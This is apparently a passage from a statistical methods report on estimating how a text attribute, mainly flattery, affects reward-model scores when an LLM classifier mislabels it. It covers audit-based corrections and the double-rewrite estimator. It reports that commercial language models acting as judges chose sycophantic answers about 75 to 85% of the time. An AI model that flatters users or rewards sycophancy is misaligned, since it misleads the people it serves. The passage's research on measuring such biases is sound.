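- The label errors must be unrelated to whatever part of the outcome the regression leaves unexplained. This excludes most differential error.
- The surplus of false positives over misses must not vary with the controls. Equal error rates in every group do not guarantee this. In the variant with two types of prompt, the classifier makes 150 more false positives than misses on factual answers, and 350 more misses than false positives on feedback.
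- The effect must be the same for all texts, or vary only with controls that the analyst has interacted with the label. Otherwise, as Farahat points out, the correction recovers the regression's own weighted mix of the ATT and the ATU.

Battaglia and colleagues' version of the correction uses only the false positives, which is enough if the classifier makes equal numbers of false positives and misses. It is reasonable to expect this of a classifier trained on the population it labels, because training pushes the number of items it flags toward the true number of positives. On the LinkedIn postings, the remote-work classifier they used made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses, judged by the employers' markings. Qwen, which had no such training, made far more misses than false positives. Most alignment researchers prompt a language model rather than train a classifier, so they should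 measure the misses separately.

Christensen and colleagues also show how to get a valid interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many simulated versions of the data. Resampling the texts with their labels does not work, because it treats the labels as correct and so cannot reproduce the bias. Taking the existing labels as the truth and corrupting them at the measured rates generally gets the bias wrong when the attribute is related to the controls.

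Their solution is a program that simulates a true label and a classifier label for every text, with the same chance of each kind of mismatch throughout the data. It generates outcomes from the simulated true labels, runs the regression on the simulated classifier labels, and records how far the coefficient moves. To account for uncertainty in the error rates, it also draws new values of F₊ and F₋ for each simulated dataset, with a spread that depends on the number of checked texts.

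### Which corrections survive differential error

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four corrections in simulations where the truth was known. They used between 1,000 and 10,000 texts, of which 100 to 400 had hand labels. Half of the texts had the attribute. In one simulation, a classifier with 72% accuracy made nondifferential errors. In another, a classifier with 74% accuracy missed the attribute more often and produced fewer false positives as the outcome rose, and the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign.

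| Method | How it corrects | Nondifferential error | Differential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-likelihood | Puts summary error rates into a likelihood | Biased when few texts have hand labels | Biased |
| Calibration | Replaces each label with a prediction of the true attribute, then combines the result with an estimate from hand-labelled texts | Recovers the effect | Biased, nearly as badly as no correction when few texts have hand labels |
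| Multiple imputation | Fills in the true attribute many times, using the outcome among other things | Recovers the effect | Recovers the effect, less precisely |
| Full likelihood | Estimates how the label depends on the attribute, the outcome and the controls | Recovers the effect | Recovers the effect |

The two methods that worked with differential error use the outcomes of the hand-labelled texts to learn how the errors relate to the outcome. Of the four methods, only pseudo-likelihood can be applied with summary error rates alone. Its failure with nondifferential error seems specific to this version, which leaves out how common the attribute is. Its failure with differential error is more fundamental, because the same two error rates are compatible with any difference in reward between the flattery the labeller missed and the flattery it caught.

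### Error rates from another model or dataset

If the texts in two datasets are equally easy to classify, an analyst can reuse a miss rate and a false-positive rate from one on the other even when the amount of flattery differs, but can't reuse an FDR or an FOR. An analyst who measured the FDR and FOR where only 5% of responses flatter, then used them in the running example, would get a corrected effect of 1.7. F₊ and F₋ can't be reused either, because they are shares of all texts.

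Even the miss rate and the false-positive rate can change when a different model writes the texts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using Mistral Large to judge whether each answer was correct. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

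Gemma's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, placing Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

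Fiedler corrects an outcome, and so do Lee and colleagues, because the judge's label is what they want to average or compare. In this report's main problem, the label decides which texts count as treated, so it needs a different formula. When a judge mislabels a yes/no outcome at the same rates in both groups, the difference between the groups is multiplied by J, so dividing by J corrects it. Dividing the running example's 0.705 by its J of 0.65 would wrongly give 1.08, because the bias from mislabeling a treatment also depends on how common the attribute is.

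Correcting one model's estimate with the classifier's error rates on another model's responses is risky here too. Suppose flattery raises the reward by 1.0 in responses from two models, and 20% of each model's responses flatter. The classifier misses 30% of the flattering responses from both models, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's plain responses and 10% of the second's. The uncorrected effects are 0.70 and 0.56. If the analyst corrects both with the first model's error rates, they become 1.00 and 0.76. The correction brings each estimate closer to the truth but widens the false difference between the models from 0.15 to 0.24.

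Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to use shared error rates, but sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval for Mistral Large included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3 to 16 points.

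## Correcting with hand-checked texts and their outcomes

An analyst who can match each audited response to its reward can measure whether the flattery a classifier misses receives higher rewards than the flattery it catches, which error rates alone cannot show. The readers still judge flattery without seeing the rewards, which the analyst adds afterwards.

### The weighted audit alone

The simplest method ignores the labels of the responses nobody read. Take the version of the running example in which missed flattery scores 0.5 higher than caught flattery. Comparing flagged with unflagged responses gives an effect of 0.56 there, and correcting with error rates gives 0.80. An audit of 300 flagged and 700 unflagged responses finds this on average:

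| | Responses read | Average reward | Weight | Responses they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, flattering | 233 | 1.85 | 6.0 | 1,400 |
| Flagged, plain | 67 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 400 |
| Unflagged, flattering | 51 | 2.35 | 11.7 | 600 |
| Unflagged, plain | 649 | 1.00 | 11.7 | 7,600 |

The weighted average reward of the flattering responses is (1,400 × 1.85 + 600 × 2.35) / 2,000 = 2.0. The plain responses average 1.0, so the estimated effect is the correct 1.0. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.94, because the tactful flattery that the classifier missed would count for too little.

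Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that this kind of weighted analysis gives valid estimates and confidence intervals but doesn't use the information in the other labels. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each of the four groups, the 95% interval is about 0.85 to 1.15. Reading all 10,000 responses would narrow it to between 0.95 and 1.05.

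### Adding the unaudited labels

To use the other 9,000 labels, the analyst calculates a quantity from all the labels, then adds the audit's estimate of how far it is from the truth. With L for the label, A for the true attribute, Y for the reward and π for a response's probability of being audited, the two quantities needed are:

number of flattering responses = sum of L over all responses + sum of (A − L) / π over audited responses

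their total reward = sum of L × Y over all responses + sum of (A − L) × Y / π over audited responses

Correctly labelled responses add nothing to the second sums. Each miss adds 11.7 to the count and each false positive subtracts 6. On average, the example gives:

number of flattering responses = 1,800 + 600 − 400 = 2,000

their total reward = 2,990 + 1,410 − 400 = 4,000

The flattering responses therefore have an average reward of 2.0. The rewards of all 10,000 responses total 12,000, which leaves 8,000 for the 8,000 plain ones, an average of 1.0. The correction works despite the differential error because the 1,410 comes from the missed responses' own rewards.

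Survey statisticians have long used estimators of this form. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the approach its current name, prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

### Replacing the treatment with a corrected value

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, applies the same idea to each text separately. They developed it for studies in which the outcome is mislabelled, and they say it does not cover text used as a predictor. The algebra also works for a mislabelled treatment, but there is one easy mistake to make in applying it.

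Let g be a prediction of the true attribute, between 0 and 1, from information available for every text. It could be the label itself, or the output of a model that combines the label with the reward and the type of prompt. Let R be 1 for an audited text and 0 for any other. The corrected treatment is

Ã = g + (R / π) × (A − g)

Each text has a probability π of being audited. If it is audited, Ã is g + (A − g) / π, and otherwise Ã is g. On average, Ã is g + (A − g), which equals A however bad the prediction g is. For example, a missed response with A = 1 and g = 0 has an 8.5% chance of getting the value 11.7 and otherwise gets 0, so its value averages 1.

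The analyst then chooses μ1 and μ0, the average rewards with and without flattery, so that both of these sums over all texts are zero:

sum of Ã × (Y − μ1) = 0

sum of (1 − Ã) × (Y − μ0) = 0

The estimated effect is μ1 − μ0. If g is simply the label, this gives exactly the estimate in the previous section.

An ordinary regression of reward on Ã gives a biased estimate. In the running example, the estimated effect would be about 0.16 instead of 1.0, because the regression divides by the variance of the treatment, and values such as 11.7 and −5 make the variance of Ã about six times that of A. If the outcome is the mislabelled variable instead, the analyst can use the corrected values in a regression as they are.

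The validation-sample correction of Ludwig and colleagues avoids this problem by correcting the numerator and the denominator of the regression separately. If L and A now stand for lists containing a constant, the treatment and any controls, the formula is

corrected coefficients = (average of LL′ − audit average of [LL′ − AA′])⁻¹ × (average of LY − audit average of [L − A]Y)

With a yes/no treatment and no controls, the correction uses the same corrected count and total reward as before. Ludwig and colleagues assume a simple random audit, so the audit averages need weights if the audit was stratified. They also give a simpler correction for mislabelled outcomes, which regresses the labelling errors on the explanatory variables and subtracts the resulting coefficient. The main text prints that formula with a plus sign where the appendix correctly has a minus.

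### Known probabilities and cross-fitting

This correction requires the analyst to know π for every text, and π must never be zero. π may depend on the label, the reward or anything else recorded beforehand, because dividing by π compensates for reading some kinds of text more often. Egami and colleagues show that when π is known, the estimates are consistent and the intervals are valid in large samples, even if the labels are badly biased. If the analyst has to estimate both π and g from the data, consistency requires at least one of the two models to be right, and valid intervals require further conditions.

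If g comes from a model trained on audited texts, the analyst should not use that model to predict those same texts. It may have partly memorised the verdicts on them, which would make A − g smaller for them than for the rest of the data. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. Egami and colleagues split the data into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the audited texts in the other four. Cross-fitting is unnecessary if g is the original label, unless someone tuned the labelling prompt on the audited texts.

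### How much precision the labels add

For the estimates in this section, Farahat splits the variance into two parts:

variance = σ² / N + sum over groups of W² × (1 − n / N_group) × S² / n

The first part is the variance that would remain if people read all N texts. In the second, W is a group's share of the texts, n is the number read out of N_group, and S is the standard deviation within the group of each text's contribution to the correction. In the running example, that contribution is

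(A − g) × (Y − c) / [p × (1 − p)], where c = (1 − p) × μ1 + p × μ0

and p is the share of responses that flatter, so c = 1.8. A better prediction makes A − g smaller and so reduces S. Labelling more texts reduces only the first part, so with 100,000 labels and the same 1,000 readings, the standard error would fall only from 0.066 to 0.065.

The next table gives standard errors for three classifiers with the same 1,000 readings. Error is nondifferential, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column uses the best possible prediction of flattery from the label and the reward together.

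| Classifier | Audit alone | With g = label | With g predicted from label and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Misses 30%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Misses 50%, wrongly flags 20% | 0.078 | 0.102 | 0.066 |

Good labels halve the standard error, a much larger reduction than doubling the audit would give. The running example's classifier helps only a little when the analyst uses its labels directly. The worst classifier makes the estimate less precise than the audit alone, because 26% of its labels are wrong and the analyst has to estimate the effect of those errors from the audit. The correction is still unbiased in large samples, but the analyst would do better to ignore these labels or turn them into predictions first.

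Farahat's simulated audits of job postings show a similar pattern with real data and a mislabelled treatment. With 600 readings, a third of them from flagged postings, the estimated effect on the treated had a standard deviation of 0.071 using the audit alone and 0.068 after adding Qwen's labels. With 300 or 1,200 readings, adding the labels made the estimate slightly less precise. The better labels also count every posting whose location is just "United States" as remote, and adding them reduced the standard deviation with 600 readings from 0.066 to 0.049. Across all the audit designs, they reduced it by about a quarter, as much as making the audit 1.8 times as large would.

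The gains are of similar size when the outcome is mislabelled. Egami and colleagues studied which legislators propose bills about the economy. Adding GPT-3's labels, which were 68% accurate, to the hand labels reduced the typical error of the estimates by 14%. Giving GPT-3 five examples raised the reduction to 31%. The gain can be much smaller. With 100 hand labels, adding a model's labels reduced the typical error in the estimated share of toxic texts only from 5.0 to 4.9 percentage points, because the model was right about 57% of them.

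Corrected intervals are often much wider than uncorrected ones because they include uncertainty about the labels. Nakamura compared how positively Democrats and Republicans spoke about immigrants in Congress, using a classifier with about 65% accuracy. The standard error was 0.003 when the analysis treated the classifier's labels as correct, and 0.020 after correction. Even a better correction could not reduce the standard error to 0.003, because that figure leaves out the uncertainty about the labels.

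### Confounders and mislabelled outcomes

The estimates so far compare averages, which is enough if flattery is as good as randomly assigned. If there is confounding, the analyst can use an estimate that adjusts for it and correct each text's contribution to that estimate. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, do this for medical records, where both the recorded treatment and outcome may be wrong. "Two-phase" means researchers have easily collected but error-prone measurements for everyone and accurate ones for a sample.

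If the truth were known for every text, its contribution to the ATE would be

C = m1 − m0 + A × (Y − m1) / e − (1 − A) × (Y − m0) / (1 − e)

Here m1 and m0 are the predicted rewards with and without flattery, given the confounders, and e is the predicted chance that the text flatters. The average of C is right if either the reward predictions or the values of e are right, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

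The analyst can calculate C only for audited texts. For the others, a second model predicts C from the label, the recorded outcome and the confounders. If H is that prediction, the corrected contribution is

H + (R / π) × (C − H)

This has the same form as Ã, and the ATE is its average over all texts. The analyst fits m1, m0 and e on the audited texts, weighting each text by 1 / π. Barnatchez and colleagues show that when the audit probabilities are known, a poor model for H makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Confounding is then no harder to handle than if every text had been read, although unmeasured confounders remain a problem in both cases.

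The method also helps when a model labels the outcome, such as whether a user changed their mind after a conversation. The audit then has to record both the true outcome and the true attribute. Different people should judge the two, so that nobody judging an attribute such as flattery knows whether the user changed their mind.

Barnatchez and colleagues simulated data in which 20% of treatment labels were wrong and the outcomes were also mismeasured. The uncorrected estimate was severely biased, while the doubly robust estimates were approximately unbiased. Their confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as intended, except with the smallest dataset and audit. A second version of the doubly robust estimator has the same precision in very large samples, but was much less precise in these simulations because it multiplies several estimated weights together. They also propose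 choosing H to minimise the estimated variance directly, and averaging the two versions with weights that minimise the estimated variance of the average. This average was among the most precise estimators in every setting they tried.

Sometimes the variable that people must measure by hand is a confounder. In a study of flattery, the confounder could be whether the user's claim was correct, which affects both how much a model praises the user and how good its answer is. Harada and Taguri (2025), in *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling*, derive the best attainable precision for estimates of the ATE, the ATT and the ATU in this situation. They find that using the data available for every unit can substantially improve precision in some settings where the outcome influences which units researchers measure in full.

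### Correcting within strata

In the variant with two types of prompt, correcting the regression coefficient would recover only 1.6, which is neither the ATT nor the ATU. Farahat therefore corrects the count and the total reward within each stratum (here, each type of prompt) and then averages.

| Type of prompt | Flagged | Misses added | False positives removed | Corrected number flattering | Corrected effect |
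|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the user's writing | 1,150 | 450 | 100 | 1,500 | 2.3 |
| Factual question | 650 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 0.3 |

The corrected counts and effects again give the ATT of 1.8, the ATU of 0.8 and the ATE of 1.0, this time without assuming that the errors are nondifferential within each type.

For the job postings, this procedure raised the estimated effect on the treated from 0.081 to between 0.12 and 0.13, and the effect on the untreated from 0.124 to between 0.20 and 0.21. The ranges reflect the two ways of treating undetermined postings. The audit alone gave a similar effect on the treated but an effect of 0.26 on the untreated. The audit contained only a few remote postings in the groups where remote work was rare, and those groups count most toward the effect on the untreated, so the labels of the unread postings helped most in those groups.

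More strata also mean fewer errors in each one. Reading 700 unflagged responses at random would turn up about 13 misses among factual answers, and the reward that all 150 missed responses earn would have to be estimated from those 13. In Farahat's simulations, small audits with Qwen's labels underestimated the effect on the untreated by up to 0.04. A few broad strata are safer than many narrow ones, as long as they still adjust for the confounding. For confidence intervals, Farahat repeatedly resamples the full dataset and, separately, the audited texts within each group, and recalculates every effect each time.

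### Where the correction fails

Texts that someone has already checked, such as examples collected while writing the labelling prompt, can bias the correction, because nobody knows their chances of selection and some kinds of text had no chance. Suppose readers skip long responses. If 2,000 of the 8,200 unflagged responses are long and contain 400 of the 600 misses, an audit of 700 short ones, weighted to represent all 8,200, gives an estimate of only about 265 misses. The corrected effect in the differential example is then 0.88 instead of 1.0, even if missed flattery earns the same reward in long and short responses. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, since it reflects only the texts that people read. Weights can correct for uneven selection if it depended on recorded features, but the analyst still has to read some long responses, because no weighting can make up for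 a group that nobody read.

Even a properly random audit may find too few misses. If only 1% of responses flatter and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the 9,435 unflagged responses include 30 misses. Reading 700 of those responses finds two misses on average, and about one audit in ten finds none. With so few misses, the estimate depends heavily on the rewards of one or two responses. If the audit found none, a resampled interval treats the miss rate as exactly zero. The best remedy is to read more unflagged texts from the groups where flattery is most likely.

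Small audits still cause problems when errors are less rare, though the problems are milder. Ludwig and colleagues simulated corrections for mislabelled topics of congressional bills, with the topic as the outcome. The typical 95% interval contained the true value about 93% of the time with 250 hand labels, and about 90% of the time with 125.

Reading more texts doesn't correct the readers' own mistakes. With the imperfect reader from the earlier example, the estimate approaches 0.79 as the audit grows. In Nakamura's simulations, standard corrections of this kind had substantial bias and unreliable intervals when the human labels contained errors.

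Alignment datasets often contain many responses to the same prompt, and these are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 responses come from 500 prompts with 20 responses each, and the contributions of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The first part of the variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as for independent responses. In the running example, with g = label, the standard error rises from 0.066 to 0.082, even if the audit samples responses individually. If the audit instead samples whole prompts and people read all 20 responses to each, the second part grows too, and the standard error is closer to 0.15.

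Ordinary software reports 0.066 in all three cases unless the analyst specifies which responses belong together. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides bootstrap intervals for weighted, stratified and clustered audits. When responses are clustered by prompt, the bootstrap has to resample whole prompts with all their responses. Cross-fitting also has to keep all responses to a prompt in the same part of the data. Otherwise, the model predicts some responses after training on near-copies, and its errors look smaller than they would on a new prompt.

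## Unwanted changes in rewrites and the double-rewrite estimator

When a language model writes the treated texts, the estimated effect can be wrong even if every label is right. Suppose a rewriter always adds or removes flattery as instructed, but also corrects spelling and smooths awkward sentences, and these extra edits raise the reward by 0.4 points. In the running example, the true effect of flattery is 1.0. Rewriting a plain response with a reward of 1.0 to be flattering raises its reward to 2.4, so flattery appears to add 1.4. Rewriting a flattering response with a reward of 2.0 to be plain lowers its reward to 1.4, so flattery appears to add only 0.6.

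Over the 8,000 plain and 2,000 flattering responses, the estimated ATE is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.24. Rewriting more responses would only narrow the interval around 1.24. The separate estimates of the ATU (1.4) and the ATT (0.6) are further from the true values. An analyst would conclude from them that adding flattery raises reward more than twice as much as removing it lowers reward, but the whole difference comes from polish.

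A rewriter can shift the reward even if the original contains no mistakes, because reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models' writing, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some were negative, so a rewriter may also lower the reward.

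### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing two rewritten texts instead of an original and a rewrite. Their method, RATE, works as follows:

1. Sort the responses into those that have the attribute and those that lack it.
2. Tell the rewriter to reverse the attribute in each response and change nothing else.
3. Tell the rewriter to reverse the attribute again in the result, which restores the original attribute.
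4. Score both rewritten texts as answers to the original prompt, and ignore the original's own score.
5. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and average these differences.

Let Re(y, 1) be the text the rewriter returns when told to give response y the attribute, and Re(y, 0) the text it returns when told to remove it. With R for the reward, the three estimates are

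ATT = average of R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) over responses with the attribute

ATU = average of R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) over responses without it

ATE = (share with the attribute) × ATT + (share without it) × ATU

In the example, a plain response has a reward of 1.0 at first, 2.4 after one rewrite and 1.4 after two. A flattering response goes from 2.0 to 1.4 to 2.4. Both rewritten texts include the polish, so the difference between them is 1.0 whichever kind of response the analyst starts from. The extra rewrite costs little. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

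### Why the polish cancels

The proof divides a response into the attribute A, features Z that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and features V that it may change, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

- Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite replaces V with a new draw from the same distribution, whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it.
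- Off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else, so that R = g(A, Z) + h(V). Both g and h may depend on the prompt, which is the same for every version.

Take a response that has the attribute. One rewrite gives a text without the attribute and with new features V′, and another gives a text with the attribute and with new features V″. The difference between their rewards is

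g(1, Z) + h(V″) − g(0, Z) − h(V′)

V′ and V″ come from the same distribution, so h(V″) and h(V′) cancel on average, leaving g(1, Z) − g(0, Z). This equals the true effect on the original response, because h(V) appears in both potential outcomes and cancels there too. Averaging over all responses with the attribute gives the ATT. The same argument for the other responses gives the ATU, and a weighted average of the two gives the ATE. If rewards are bounded and the responses are independent draws, the estimates are unbiased, and their random error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

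The proof holds under slightly weaker assumptions than those stated. A rewriter can make different off-target changes in the two directions without causing bias, as long as those changes have the same average effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, so the result shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate, but not that any particular rewriter will.

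### When the polish does not cancel

The next table shows the estimated effect of flattery under four kinds of polish. The true effect on the original responses is always 1.0, and the rewriter always succeeds in changing the flattery.

| Value of the polish | Single rewrite of plain responses | Single rewrite of flattering responses | Double rewrite of plain responses | Double rewrite of flattering responses |
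|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in both directions | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 when adding flattery, 0.1 when removing it | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The same polish, worth 0.6 in flattering text and 0.4 in plain text | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Another 0.4 with every rewrite | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the rewriter changes a text more when it adds flattery than when it removes it. The flattering version in each pair therefore has 0.3 more polish than the plain one, and the double-rewrite estimate includes that difference in the effect of flattery. The estimate is 1.3 for both kinds of response, so the estimated ATT and ATU can agree even when both are biased.

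This failure is likely for attributes that a rewriter can add only by adding something else. For example, it has to add content to lengthen an answer. One of the answers that Reber and colleagues rewrote listed the advantages of solid-state drives and began with "Smaller form factors available." The longer version also explained what this meant. A model told to make an answer more helpful will probably add facts, examples and perhaps headings, but when told to make it less helpful, it may delete a fact and leave the headings. The double rewrite can't separate length from information, or helpfulness from formatting, if they change together in this way.

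Flattery has the same problem to a smaller degree. In the pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues use to illustrate sycophancy, the flattering answer has 24 words to the plain answer's 9, and it drops the phrase "as shown by research." If a reward model gives higher scores for length or references to evidence, those differences bias the estimate unless the analyst counts them as part of flattery.

In the third row, the rewriter polishes equally in both directions, but polish raises the reward model's score more when the response is flattering. The estimate of 1.2 is then correct for the effect of flattery on polished text, but wrong for rough text written by people. The effect on polished text may be the more useful one if the responses that matter come from a language model and are already polished.

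The last row violates an easily overlooked part of the first assumption, that the rewriter replaces off-target features rather than adding to them. Correcting spelling meets this requirement because nothing is left to correct on a second pass. But if the rewriter makes a text slightly more formal each time, a text rewritten twice has twice the added formality of a text rewritten once, and the double rewrite reverses the sign of the single rewrite's error instead of removing it.

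### How to look for these failures

An original and its double rewrite have the same attribute, so any systematic difference between their rewards comes from off-target changes. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for rewrites of sentiment in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and found a clear shift in rewards. Such a shift is a good reason not to trust single rewrites, but it doesn't show whether the double-rewrite estimator is safe, because the shift also occurs when the off-target changes cancel perfectly in that estimator.

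The gap between the shifts for the two kinds of original is a useful warning of bias only if the attribute is as good as randomly assigned. In the second row of the table, the shift is 0.4 for flattering originals and 0.1 for plain ones, and the gap of 0.3 is exactly the bias. But a gap can also arise because the originals differ. In Reber and colleagues' typo experiment, a misspelled film review gained 2.0 points from two rewrites, while a review without typos gained 0.1. The rewriter treated both directions the same way, but only one review had typos to correct. Subtracting the gap from the double-rewrite estimate in effect brings back the comparison between the original flattering and plain responses, with any confounding it contains.

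Comparing the two rewritten texts directly is more informative. Apart from the attribute, they should match on average in length, spelling mistakes, formatting and number of factual claims. If the flattering versions are 15 words longer, the analyst can estimate roughly how much 15 extra words change the reward model's score. Unmeasured features can still differ, and the analyst can at best bound their effect.

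A third rewrite can show whether unwanted changes build up, because a plain response flatters the user after both one rewrite and three. In the last row of the table, the reward would be 2.4 after one rewrite and 3.2 after three, while in the first row it would be 2.4 both times. To look for interactions, the analyst can add the same spelling mistakes to both texts in a pair and score them again. If the difference between their rewards changes, the effect of the attribute depends on how polished the text is.

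### Experiments with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in two settings where they had good reason to expect an effect near zero. One was the experiment with typos and initial vowels, which used the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. They increased the share of misspelled words in reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. As the typos increased, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate both made an initial vowel appear to lower the reward more and more, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

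In the other test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is, and estimated how a review's length affects that score. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the most extreme sample, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The difference in means rose steeply with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became steadily more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

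A similar experiment used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward was unknown but probably positive, and it should not depend on how strongly helpfulness and complexity are correlated in the sample. The difference in means grew with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

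The typo experiment is the clearest evidence that the second rewrite matters, but it is an easy case. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever way it is changing the first letter, so the assumptions hold almost by design. The HelpSteer experiment involves a harder attribute, but it cannot detect the most likely failure, which is that the rewriter creates new differences by making unequal unwanted changes in the two directions. If it adds 0.4 of polish in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the double rewrite gives 1.3 at every level of correlation. A constant estimate therefore shows only that the rewriter has erased differences between the originals.

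### The shrinking length bias

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. The double-rewrite estimates were much smaller than the differences in means for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long responses may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. The developers of one of the three models had tried to remove several biases from FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, they reduced length bias less than the difference in means implied, and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

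The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers with their scores, and four of these were short originals. When GPT-4o lengthened the four, their average reward rose by 0.029, from 0.109 to 0.138. When a second rewrite shortened them again, the average fell by only 0.004. Most of the apparent reward for length was therefore a reward for having been rewritten, though four answers are too few to measure the effect.

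Part of the drop may instead occur because "longer" and "shorter" are relative instructions, so a text that has been lengthened and then shortened need not return to its original length. After both rewrites, the answer on solid-state drives still had a full clause comparing their size with that of hard disks, where the original had four words. If the shortened versions remain fairly long, the two texts differ less in length than the analyst intended, and the estimate is too small. The information that comes with added length pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. The analyst could check for the length problem by reporting the word counts of both versions.

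The three reward models and the version of GPT-4o that did the rewriting are also old (all from around 2024), and the size of the length effect could be quite different in newer models. *One Bias After Another* found that it can even change sign. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems and then made its correct answers more verbose, which raised their average length from 171 to 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer reward models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias.

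This experiment used single rewrites, so off-target changes could have affected it too. The risk is probably smaller than with film reviews written by people, because the same model wrote both versions and the style didn't change from human to machine. But a rewriter that triples the length of a solution may also make it less clear, and a reward model could reasonably penalise that.

### Five attributes and human readers

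Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. They studied length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate one attribute, then rewrote the result to reduce it. Four reward models scored the two rewritten texts, and three commercial language models chose between them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Every pair starts from an ordinary answer, so the results correspond to the ATU, which for jargon is the effect of adding it to answers that have little rather than removing it from answers that are full of it.

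Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Like people, the reward models split roughly evenly on sycophancy, but the commercial language models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with one of these commercial models as a judge could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy.

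People and models judged the same texts, so they cannot have disagreed because they read different wording, but off-target changes in the rewrites could still explain the disagreement. If the version with jargon is also longer, and length affects models' judgments more than people's, then length accounts for part of the gap between them.

Using preference rates instead of average rewards also weakens the case for the double rewrite, because the proof applies only to averages. Suppose an attribute adds exactly 0.2 to the reward of every response. With perfect rewrites, the version with the attribute would always score higher. If each rewrite makes random off-target changes whose effect on the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference is still 0.2, but the version with the attribute scores higher only 61% of the time. The reward models and judges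 in the study preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of cases. That could mean a mixed preference, or a consistent one obscured by noise in the rewrites. Reporting the average difference in reward alongside the preference rate would help distinguish the two.

The paper also used rewrites to reduce the biases. It added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated attribute was the one to reject, and retrained the reward models. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

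### How researchers make and check rewrites now

The double rewrite has not become standard. Several recent studies instead try to make single rewrites more precise, or compare them in a way that limits the effect of off-target changes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe RATE's correction in *RewardExplainer* but test their explanations of a reward model's choices with single rewrites. Given two responses to the same prompt, they add a behavior to the lower-scoring one and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second. Requiring both is a sensible safeguard against polish. If a behavior has no effect and polish adds 0.4, the reward rises both times and the explanation fails. But a behavior with a real effect of 0.3 fails too, because removing it raises the reward by 0.1. An explanation could also pass when the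 behavior has no effect, since almost any disturbance might lower an unusually high score or raise an unusually low one.

An analyst with single rewrites in both directions can also average the two estimates with equal weights. In the running example, this gives (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0 without a second rewrite. This method works only if the effect is the same for both kinds of response and both kinds need the same amount of polishing. It would fail in the typo experiment, where only one group had spelling mistakes.

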